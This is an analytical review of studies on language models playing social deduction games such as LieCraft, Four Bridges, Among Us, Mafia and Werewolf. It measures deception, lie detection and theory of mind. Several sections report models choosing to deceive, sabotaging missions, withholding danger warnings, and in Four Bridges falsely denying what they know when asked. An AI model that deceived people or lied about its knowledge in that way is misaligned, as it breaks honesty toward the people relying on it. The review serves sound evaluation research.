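The rules of Werewolf push every wolf to lie, so the game cannot show whether a model would choose to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) gives agents that choice. Five agents play three missions together. At the start of each mission, every agent secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn what everyone chose.

The players pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that may help or harm the mission. They then see all five cards in shuffled order and discuss who played what. At the end of the mission, the cooperators vote on whom to accuse. The defectors earn a bonus if they play enough harmful cards or if the group gives up early, as long as the cooperators don't catch any of them. A few harmful cards are weak evidence of a defector, because even five cooperators playing as well as possible have about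 a 9% chance of playing three through bad luck.

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using the same rules in ten settings that ranged from a fantasy quest to a hospital. Every model defected sometimes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 95% of missions and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20%. Some models behaved very differently depending on the setting. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, always cooperated in the insurance setting but only 12% of the time in the policing setting.

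Olson and colleagues measured how well models lied by how often a defector's sabotage succeeded. They measured how well models detected defectors with an accusation score that gives more credit when there are fewer defectors to find. Models that scored higher on one measure tended to score higher on the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at sabotage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at accusing.

Both results come from the role Claude chose least, defector, which it took in about 5% of missions. More than 90% of those defections were in two settings, the fantasy quest and a crime story. The crime story reverses the usual morality, since cooperators carry out a criminal job and defectors side with undercover police. Claude may be a skilled liar, but this is a narrow basis for ranking it first.

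GPT-4o sorted the defectors' deceptive remarks by type, and people who checked 100 of its labels mostly agreed. The models mainly tried to influence the others or shift the blame. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Among Us, where agents deceived others while still talking about their tasks.

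*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without assigning any agent a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to a pair, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has this information.

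Three other language models label each message without knowing the roles or the outcome. A program then combines the labels with the facts of the game, such as which room was deadly and where the agent went. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs by this measure. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include keeping quiet about the danger. They classed only one run as misleading the others with a false statement. More often, the informed agent suggested that another agent take the deadly room, or said nothing. They concede that an agent has a rational reason not to share its knowledge if it is told to maximise its score and told that the knowledge is secret.

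### Does lying improve faster than detection?

Agarwal and colleagues built WOLF around the hypothesis that models' ability to deceive improves faster than their ability to detect deception as they become more capable. The results can't test this, because the paper doesn't compare models or name the one that played. They show only that the wolves had the advantage in one set-up.

The best support comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who had 18 models from April 2025 or earlier play 2,054 games of Among Us. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but about equally good crewmates.

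These ratings are based on wins, though, and an impostor can win through well-timed killings without lying well. The ratings may also hide improvements in detection. A crewmate has four teammates and an impostor has only one, so the same gain in skill would probably raise a crewmate's rating less.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measures players' beliefs in more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models. Just before and just after each discussion, every player states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. If the crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the impostor scores 0.1 for deception.

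When copies of one model filled every seat, all 21 models had negative scores, meaning that discussion made their impostors look more suspicious. Among the open models, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception. Models that were good at detection also tended to have less successful impostors when they played against themselves, which is the opposite of what one would expect if lying improved faster than detection.

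Mirakhor also checked whether win-based ratings reflect these skills. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with detection (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with deception (0.22), so ratings like those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso may not measure lying well.

Mirakhor's set-up probably favours detection, however. The program flags claims about someone's location that contradict the game record for listeners, and it offers impostors three ready-made lies. A negative score also doesn't prove that a lie failed, because discussion may tend to expose impostors anyway, and a good lie could limit the damage.

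Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated the skills in a four-player version of Mafia. The mafioso kills a villager on the first night, while the detective learns who the mafioso is. The last villager then has to decide which of the two to believe. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the detective is better by 1 and v is 1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time. If v is 2, the figure is 12%, and if v is 0, the villager might as well toss a coin.

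Costa and Vicente tested ten models across 14,000 games and found that larger models did not consistently do better. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, identified the mafioso most often, 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so least often, at 50.6%. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning toward believing the detective, then voted to arrest her.

The claim that deception outpaces detection therefore rests mainly on win-based ratings of models from early 2025, and Mirakhor's direct measurements suggest the opposite. LieCraft's results don't fit either account well, since the two skills rose together. The skills' rates of improvement are also hard to compare because each study measures them in different units.

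### How an accusation changes a listener's beliefs

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, published by Yu-Yu Yang and colleagues in September 2026, isolates the effect of a single accusation, whereas detection scores don't show what persuaded a listener. The researchers had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or directly accused them. Two of the researchers checked 150 of these messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

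The tested model takes the place of a surviving village-side player and reads the game up to the message. It rates the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It then reads the message and its earlier ratings, and reports how far each belief has shifted, again from −3 to +3.

Yang and colleagues tested 29 open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 40 configurations. Before the accusation, models in every size group on average rated actual wolves as more wolf-like than villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion parameters.

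A direct accusation raised listeners' suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points if it came from a villager and by 0.74 if it came from a wolf. Expressing only a suspicion had about half that effect. Direct accusations also lowered listeners' suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for wolves.

The next table shows how much listeners' suspicion of the accused rose, depending on what they already thought of the accuser. It combines both kinds of message. The last column comes from a small additional test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

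| Listener's view of the accuser | Villager accuses, all 40 | Wolf accuses, all 40 | Wolf accuses, 30 billion parameters or more | Wolf accuses, six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

Larger models were better at resisting an accuser they already distrusted. When a distrusted wolf accused another player, models with up to 4 billion parameters became 0.30 points more suspicious of the accused and 0.56 points less suspicious of the wolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused and 0.47 points more suspicious of the wolf. The closed models shifted further in the same direction, but they too believed accusers they trusted.

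The main test includes no closed frontier models, and the additional test is preliminary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model its earlier rating may anchor its answer. Asking how far a belief has shifted may also suggest that it should shift. Six of the seven models that played the games were also tested, so some judged messages written by copies of themselves.

### When a villager should believe an accusation

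Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine the content of an accusation with how much they trust its source. To judge whether a model's change in belief is a mistake, we need to know how much a sensible listener's belief would have changed.

In an example game with seven players, two of them wolves, no one has died yet. The observer is a villager with no other information, so each of the six other players has a two in six chance, or 0.33, of being a wolf. One of the six then accuses another. The example assumes that wolves accuse only villagers and choose among the five villagers at random.

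The table lists the possible roles of the two players and the probability of each combination before the accusation. The last two columns give the chance that an accuser in that role would name this target. In one column villagers also accuse at random, and in the other they pick a wolf 60% of the time.

| Accuser | Accused | Probability beforehand | Villagers accuse at random | Villagers pick a wolf 60% of the time |
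|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Wolf | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | Villager | 4/15 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Villager | Wolf | 4/15 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| Villager | Villager | 6/15 | 1/6 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the accused is a wolf. For each row, multiply the probability beforehand by the chance of this accusation. Then divide the result for the rows where the accused is a wolf by the total for all four rows. If villagers accuse at random, this gives

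0.044 / (0.053 + 0.044 + 0.067) ≈ 0.27.

The accusation should make the observer less suspicious of the accused. A villager's random accusation contains no information, while a wolf's accusation means that the accused is innocent. If villagers pick a wolf 60% of the time, the result is

0.080 / (0.053 + 0.080 + 0.040) ≈ 0.46,

and the observer should become more suspicious. The break-even point is about 42%. Villagers therefore have to do noticeably better than chance, which is 33%, before an accusation from an unknown player counts against its target.

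The probability that the accused is a wolf depends on what the observer believes about the accuser. If the observer is certain that the accuser is a villager, the two wolves are among the other five players, so the probability is 0.40 before the accusation. A random accusation leaves it unchanged, but an accusation from a villager who picks a wolf 60% of the time raises it to 0.67. If the observer is certain that the accuser is a wolf, the accusation lowers the probability from 0.20 to zero.

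By this standard, some of the behaviour in Yang and colleagues' study is sound. Models shifted by almost the same amount for a trusted wolf (0.96) as for a trusted villager (0.94), and a listener who trusts two accusers equally has no reason to treat them differently. Any mistake came earlier, when the listener decided to trust the wolf.

The general rise in suspicion also seems justified. The study's separate averages for true and false accusations imply that villagers were right roughly 60% to 70% of the time, and that about one in ten of the wolves' accusations named a fellow wolf. At rates of 65% and 10%, an accusation from a player whose role is unknown should raise the probability that the accused is a wolf from 0.33 to about 0.53. The seven-point scale doesn't translate into probabilities, so it is impossible to say whether a shift of 0.94 is too large.

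The smaller models made a clearer error in responding to wolves they distrusted. An accusation from a probable wolf should usually make the accused player look more innocent, but these models became more suspicious of the accused.

They also gave accusers too much credit. In the 60% example, making an accusation lowers the accuser's chance of being a wolf only from 0.33 to 0.31. If the observer has good reason to think the accused is innocent, the accusation should raise the accuser's chance of being a wolf, because a wolf is twice as likely as a villager to name that player (0.2 against 0.1). A listener can work this out by asking why the accuser made the accusation, much as Ben worked out what Ana's red clue meant.

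### Honest warnings that listeners doubt

Listeners can also be too suspicious. In 79 runs of Four Bridges, the informed agent behaved honestly, usually by warning the others about the deadly room. Many listeners questioned the warning, including 84% of those played by Claude Opus 5. Of the listeners who voiced doubts, 44% later entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who didn't. When the informed agent named the deadly room outright, at least one listener still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs.

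The doubters had some reason to be suspicious, because nobody had told them that any player knew which room was deadly. A warning could easily have been a trick to keep a food room free. The value of a warning, like that of an accusation in Werewolf, depends on whether an honest speaker would have a way of knowing it was true.

Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which agent. Somebody entered the deadly room in 0.4% of honest runs, down from 88%. Clearer warnings may explain some of this improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra now named the deadly room in every run.

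Deception by the informed agents also fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90% to zero. But the number of runs in which the informed agent misled the others with a false statement rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. In nearly all of these runs, another player asked the informed agent whether it knew, and the agent denied it.

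## Scoring stated beliefs and checking them against actions

In Among Us, impostors' win-based ratings are barely related to how well they lie, and Mirakhor found that two other rating systems fitted to the same games were no better at measuring this skill. To find out what an agent believes about the other players, an evaluator has to ask it.

An agent's stated belief is useful only if the evaluator can check it against something. In Werewolf, the game program records who the wolves are. But if a player named Ana gives the clue "red" in Hanabi, only she can say why, so the evaluator has to compare the players' statements about her reason with each other.

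### Scoring a suspicion

To score the crewmates' stated suspicions, Mirakhor counts the correct answer as 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. The score is 1 minus the average squared error. Suppose there is one impostor among four other players. A crewmate who gives the impostor a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.2, 0.1 and 0 scores

1 − (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0) / 4 = 0.965.

A crewmate who has noticed nothing and gives everyone a 0.25 chance of being an impostor still scores 0.81, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The table compares the average scores of the 21 models, each playing with copies of itself, with the score a player would get by knowing only the number of impostors.

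| Players | Models' average | Knowing only the number of impostors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The last column assumes that nobody has died yet, and one death would lower its values by at most 0.04. The scores don't establish Mirakhor's conclusion that "detection is solved". The models beat the uninformed player when there is one impostor, but they are about level with it when there are two. They may have had some idea who the impostors were and lost points through overconfidence, since squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily.

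Mirakhor also checked whether players were calibrated, meaning that when they state a probability of 0.7, they are right about 70% of the time. In games between different models, each model's stated probabilities were off by less than 0.02 on average. However, an agent that always gave the same sensible figure would be off by only about 0.022, so good calibration is weak evidence that a model can tell players apart.

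The size of the error also depends on how the model is asked for its belief. With the open models, Mirakhor could also ask "Is this player the impostor?" and read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. When copies of one model played together, these probabilities were off by 0.22 to 0.42, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the probabilities the models wrote out. The two methods probably measure somewhat different things. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to the smaller amount of data, but each model made as many as 9,000 predictions, which fall into 15 groups, and chance alone should not produce errors that large.

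### Reading a clue and forecasting the reading

LLM-Hanabi, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2025, scores beliefs about a partner's intentions. Each agent sees the position and the last ten moves, reasons step by step, and replies with a move and statements about the clue. After the game, another language model rates how well the statements match from 0 to 10.

Suppose Ana gives Ben a clue because she wants him to play his red 2, and she predicts that he will understand this. If Ben writes that she wants him to keep the card, his first-order score and her second-order score are both low. If she had predicted his mistake, her second-order score would be high even though the clue still failed. The second-order score therefore measures how well she knows her partner, not how good her clue was.

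Liang and colleagues tested 14 models in teams of five, with 30 to 50 games each. The table converts their game scores from a 100-point scale to the usual 25 points. The belief scores are out of 100.

| Model | Hanabi score | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.5 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.1 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 | 86.7 | 67.1 |
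| Qwen3-30B | 4.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 72.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

All 14 models scored lower on second-order theory of mind than on first-order. Liang and colleagues take this to mean that models interpret a clue fairly well but are much worse at predicting how someone else will interpret it. That seems plausible and fits the misread clue in small Hanabi, where Gemini 3 Pro assumed that GPT-5.2 would work out which of two cards the clue meant.

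The game scores are strangely low. DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.0 in teams of five in Yao and colleagues' benchmark and 7.5 here. One possible cause is that the prompt requires the number in a clue to be "an integer from 0 to 4", although the cards run from 1 to 5, so an agent that followed it literally could never give a number clue for a 5.

The belief scores also have weaknesses. Agents in a team are copies of one model, so they may phrase their statements alike. Vague statements also match more easily than precise ones. If both players write only that the clue gives information about a red card, the judge could reasonably call that agreement, though neither has said what Ben should do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased but report no comparison of its scores with human ones.

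### Does reading partners well cause good play?

Across the 14 models, game score correlates more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that accurately interpreting a partner matters more for cooperation than predicting the partner's interpretation, and that developers should work on accurate interpretation first.

Fourteen models are too few to support that ranking. The margin of error puts the first correlation between about 0.4 and 0.9, and the second between about 0.1 and 0.85. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine, according to a test that accounts for both scores coming from the same models.

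Even a secure correlation would not establish its cause. A model that reasons well in general will probably interpret clues better, but it will also be better at tracking the cards, calculating risks and following the rules. Some results in the table suggest that these other abilities matter a great deal. Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same first-order score, but Qwen scores nearly five times as many points. Llama 3.3 70B has the second-best second-order score of the 14 models but averages fewer than two points.

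*SocialGym* (2026) uses a set of games to test language models' social skills. It compared models' Elo ratings in hidden-role games with their scores on two written tests of theory of mind and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test general knowledge and reasoning. The ratings correlated with scores on both kinds of test, at 0.75 to 0.90. If tests of general knowledge and reasoning predict success at hidden-role games about as well as tests of theory of mind do, that success is poor evidence for theory of mind in particular.

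Comparing moves within a single model's games would be more informative, because the model's general ability stays the same. Liang and colleagues' records should make it possible to check, for each clue, whether the receiver interpreted it correctly and whether the next move was good. If each model moved better after correct interpretations, that would be decent evidence that the interpretations matter. The comparison would still need to account for some clues being easier both to interpret and to act on.

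### Decrypto

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) tried to remove these other abilities from the test by using Decrypto, a word game that needs no arithmetic, no map and very little state tracking.

Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a hint for the keyword matching each digit. If the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane and the code is 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both guess the code, and then everyone sees it. Eve does not know the keywords, but she learns from the revealed codes which number each earlier hint belongs to. The pair loses if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and wins if neither happens in eight turns.

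On the first turn, Eve can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. Later, if the hints for number 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", another hint about storms will give that number away. Alice has to find a hint that Bob can connect to the keyword "thunder" but Eve can't connect to the earlier hints. Bob can do better if he considers what Alice expects Eve to think, which is a second-order belief, because a hint that fits the earlier ones too neatly may be meant for a different keyword.

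#### What did you think was in the box?

Lupu and colleagues added two tests to the game, both based on experiments in developmental psychology. In one classic experiment, a child sees a Smarties box and then learns that it contains pencils. The experimenter asks what the child thought was inside before it was opened, and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both.

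In Decrypto, Eve takes the child's role and the keywords take the place of the pencils. She answers three questions in separate prompts. In the first, she guesses the keywords. The other two reveal the keywords, and she says what she had thought they were in one and what a second eavesdropper who doesn't know them would guess in the other. The researchers count only turns on which her original guess was wrong.

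Eve can pass under a weak or a strong standard. Under the weak standard, she only has to give an answer that differs from the real keywords, which shows that she knows they were hidden. Most models did well at this. Under the strong standard, she has to repeat her original guess exactly, which no model did more than 10% of the time.

The strong standard is arguably unfair. A child can remember having thought of Smarties, but Eve answers each question without seeing her other answers, so she has to reconstruct a guess at four words. The standard makes even less sense for the second eavesdropper, who might reasonably guess "storm" where Eve guessed "lightning". The failures show that the models are inconsistent, but not that they can't represent a false belief, and the results under the weak standard suggest that most of them can.

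#### What will Eve guess?

The other test adapts Jean Piaget's three-mountains problem, in which a child must work out how a scene looks from someone else's position. Alice gives Eve hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time.

Some models predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has a 1-in-24 chance. Prompts stressing that Eve does not know the keywords made little difference. Like the three-year-old who points to the toy box, the models apparently based their answers on what they knew Alice knew, not on what Eve knew.

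Llama did worse than the others by one measure, the share of Eve's guesses that it predicted correctly. But Eve guesses the true code 52% of the time, so an Alice who always names the true code will be right that often without considering Eve's position. As in the original chocolate story, two ways of reasoning can produce the same score.

Lupu and colleagues also think Alice failed to act on her belief. If she really expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen other hints. This is persuasive, but the models gave their predictions only after choosing the hints, and may not have considered Eve's guess until they were asked.

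The newer reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were among those that did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, which was released in 2024. The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps in theory of mind to those of children under five. All of these models have long been superseded, so the result is better evidence that theory of mind need not improve with reasoning than it is of what current models can do.

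#### Decoding hints from people

To compare the models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same hints and Eve's original guesses, but with a different player as Bob.

| Who decodes the human hints | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
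| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 4.7 |
| Two word-similarity programs | 0% | 2.7 and 3.1 |

The word-similarity programs match each hint to the closest keyword. When paired with each other, they outplay all the language models tested in full games, but they fail with hints from people, much as a Hanabi program with a private code fails with unfamiliar partners. The language models did no better with copies of themselves than with other models, although a copy should be the easiest partner to predict.

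The comparison favors people because the human Alice could adjust her hints after seeing how her partner guessed, while a model that replaces him gets hints meant for somebody else. Ten games is also a very small sample. Still, every model tested did worse than the human partners, and most did much worse.

### Separating rules from social reasoning in Avalon

Avalon is a social deduction game in which most players are good and try to complete three quests, while a hidden evil minority tries to make the quests fail. Avalon-ToM-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, divides theory of mind in this game into four tasks. The 28 models tested did better on knowledge of the rules than on reasoning about the other players, two abilities that a Hanabi score does not separate.

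*AVCORP* (2026) provides a more detailed answer key for the same game. It is a collection of positions from games with three good and two evil players. In each position, a player called the Investigator speaks last and sets out the beliefs behind its conclusion, including what the others think of one another. Researchers can use this to check whether a model that correctly spots a lie also understands why the liar told it.

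### Do decisions follow stated beliefs?

*Position* recommends measuring prediction and choice separately, in games such as Hanabi, Codenames and Taboo, because models may predict well and still choose badly. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did something similar with Werewolf in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

They took 500 positions from Game Arena transcripts and showed nine models everything one village-side player could see. For each position, they asked 16 questions about whether a particular player was a wolf. Three asked for the likelihood in different formats, and the other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked the model to imagine casting the final vote and decide whether to exile the player. Others asked it to vote for exile if the probability was above a given threshold, weigh the harm of a wrong exile against that of a missed wolf, or accept or decline a bet.

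Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as the model's belief, could explain all 16 answers. If z is the belief, they assume that the chance p of voting for exile follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β differ from question to question and β is positive. A high β means that the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as its belief passes some threshold. A β near zero means that its belief hardly affects its vote. The researchers estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest.

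Given two cases with different answers, the most capable models put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This range also covers two other subjects, screening patients for kidney disease and forecasting survey results. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B did much worse. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the answers together, so an evaluator can usually just ask the model for a probability.

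The wording also affected weaker models' choices. A threshold of 33% should lead to the same choice as a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, but these models often took the bet only at higher confidence. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study.

This is good evidence that capable models have consistent beliefs, in the sense that one number predicts many of their answers. It doesn't show that the beliefs are correct, since a villager with consistent but false beliefs would also pass. The votes also had no consequences, and many of the prompts told the model how to turn a probability into a decision, which tests whether it follows instructions. In a real debate, a player has to work out how to make that decision while considering what the others will think of its vote.

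Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a position five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers about the same position came from differences in the preceding reasoning. An evaluator who asks a fresh copy of the model may therefore get an answer that differs from the belief on which the agent acted. It is better to ask after the agent has reasoned and to keep that reasoning in the prompt.

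### A vote against one's own belief

Suppose six players are alive and one of them is a wolf. Gita, a villager, states that the probability of being the wolf is 0.60 for Dora, 0.25 for Emil, and 0.05 for each of the other three. She then votes to exile Emil.

Gita's vote to exile Emil appears to contradict her stated belief, since exiling Dora would remove the wolf 60% of the time and exiling Emil only 25% of the time. If Gita decides alone, she either made a mistake or used different probabilities from the ones she stated.

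But suppose she votes last, in a game that breaks ties at random. Emil and Finn have two votes each, and Dora has none. A vote for Dora can't exile her. It would leave the tie in place, and the chance of removing the wolf would be

(0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.15.

A vote for Emil raises that chance to 0.25, so it is the better vote even though Gita suspects Dora far more.

A wolf may also vote against its partner to look innocent, and a seer may go along with the village to avoid drawing attention. To tell whether Gita made a mistake, an evaluator therefore needs the voting order, the votes so far and her private reasoning. Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by telling the model that its only decision is whether to exile one particular player.

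### Giving agents a set of beliefs

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) supplied the agents with beliefs about other players' roles. They ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, with the same DeepSeek model playing every player. For each agent, a separate program estimated the others' roles from claims, votes and deaths, using only information available to that agent. The program then gave the agent a list of its main suspects, with instructions to treat the list as a guide.

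After each event, the program adjusts the log odds of a player having a role, log(p / (1 − p)), by

weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source.

Suppose an agent's suspicion of Dora is 0.30, and someone makes an accusation for which the first two factors multiply to 0.8. The suspicion rises to 0.49 if the accuser is fully credible, and to 0.39 if the accuser's credibility is one half. Gao and colleagues set the factors by hand, so the results are rough estimates and don't follow from Bayes' rule.

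In 200 pairs of games with matched starting conditions, the village won 20.5% of games without the beliefs and 39.0% with them. The witch, who can poison one player, also became more careful. Without the beliefs, witches used the poison in 29 games, poisoning someone on their own side in 22 and a wolf in seven. With the beliefs, they used it in 11 games, poisoning someone on their own side in four and a wolf in seven.

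The other results don't fit the idea that better beliefs led to better decisions. The village won 25.3% of its games when only its side received the beliefs, and 31.3% when only the wolves received them. If the beliefs helped by improving the villagers' judgement, giving them to the wolves alone should not have helped the village more.

The agents also chose the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure exaggerates how much they ignored the advice, because it includes the wolves. A wolf's top suspects are its known partners, whom it will rarely want to attack. When only the village side had the beliefs, its players chose the top suspect 37% of the time. The advice also wasn't very good. In those games the top suspect was a wolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random pick from the eight other players, three of whom were wolves.

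Pressing the agents to follow the program more closely did not help. Their match with the program rose from 25% to 28%, and the village's share of wins fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues suspect that the program's estimates were often too close together to be worth following. If the program estimates suspicion at 0.36 for one player and 0.34 for another, an agent loses very little by choosing the second.

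Part of the gain may come from the prompt given to the agents without beliefs, which was written around beliefs and then had them removed. This could have made those agents play worse than agents with an ordinary prompt. A repeat of the full version under heavier computing load won only 30.0% of 100 games, although no model calls failed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the cause, and they describe the improvement only as an association.

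The researchers propose sorting votes against the program's advice into harmful mistakes, justified departures and strategic moves, but they have not yet done so on a large scale. The overall match rate therefore can't show how often an agent was wrong to ignore the advice. The beliefs are also all first-order, since the program estimates who is a wolf but not what each player thinks the others believe. Whether Dora's lie works depends on these second-order beliefs, which no player in these games was given any help with.

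## Testing for surface cues, and why the reasoning breaks

A model playing a villager in Werewolf can win without working out what the other players want. If wolves hesitate or dodge questions more than villagers do, the model can vote for whoever looks most suspicious and usually be right. Hesitation is a surface cue, an observable sign that can guide a correct move without any reasoning about goals. A villager who thinks about motives will usually vote for the same person, so even a perfect record does not show which method a model is using.

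Telling the two apart requires a game in which they lead to different votes. Avni Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* (June 2026) creates one by adding a player who wants to look guilty.

### A player who wants to be exiled

The Jester, a role borrowed from human versions of the game, wins only if the others vote it out. That ends the game, and the village and the wolves both lose. The Jester loses if the wolves kill it at night or if it survives to the end.

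A suspicious player may now be a wolf, whom the villagers should exile, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone. A wolf knows who its partner is, so it knows that anyone else who looks guilty is either a villager or the Jester. The wolves benefit from exiling a villager but immediately lose the game if the Jester is exiled.

Mittal adapted the WOLF program for ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester. There is no seer, because a seer's nightly checks would give the village reliable information that doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. After the debate the players vote and give reasons, the accused defend themselves, and a second vote decides. The prompts for the villagers, the doctor and the wolves all include a warning not to exile a player merely for looking suspicious, since that player may be the Jester.

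The same model filled all ten seats in each game. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B played 20 games each, and in half of them the Jester received notes the model had written about what worked in earlier games.

| Model | Jester had notes | Jester won | Village won | Wolves won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 |
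| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Over all 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the village 37% and the wolves 8%. GPT-4.1's wolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 13 of their 20 games, which made the Jester the winner. The Jester had the same name in every game of a run, so the wolves might have been reacting to the name. But when Mittal shuffled the roles, GPT-4.1's wolves made this mistake even more often, in 93% of the games in which the Jester had notes.

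As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play again with shuffled roles. The village's win rate rose from 0.35 to 1.00 (11 of 11 games). Mittal concludes that the villagers had been relying on suspicious behavior as a cue all along, which worked when only wolves looked suspicious but failed when the Jester had a reason to look suspicious too.

### Could the villagers have known?

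Eleven games is a small sample, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Mittal's own test puts the odds of a gap this large arising by chance at about 1 in 3,700. Other comparisons are less reliable. DeepSeek's rise from three Jester wins to seven could easily be luck. In the 30 games without notes, the Jester and the village won 14 each, so the Jester's overall lead comes entirely from games in which it alone had notes.

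A harder question is whether the villagers could have done any better. Imagine a village that always spots the three guilty-looking players, cannot tell the Jester from the two wolves, and has to exile one of the three each day. Leaving out the night kills, it avoids the Jester on the first day with probability 2/3 and on the second with probability 1/2, so its chance of winning is

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

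GPT-4.1's villagers won 35% of their games, almost exactly what this cue-following village would win. But villagers who reasoned carefully about everyone's motives would also win only a third of the time in this simplified game if nothing the players said distinguished the Jester from a wolf.

Mittal has some evidence that the public transcripts don't reveal who the Jester is. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts of 54 finished games and guessed each player's role. It identified villagers 84% of the time but the Jester only 25%, the same as guessing at random among the four roles. Mittal takes this as further support for the cue-following explanation, although it also weakens that explanation, because villagers who lack the information they need have not reasoned badly. But a better reader than DeepSeek-V3.1 might have found clues that it missed.

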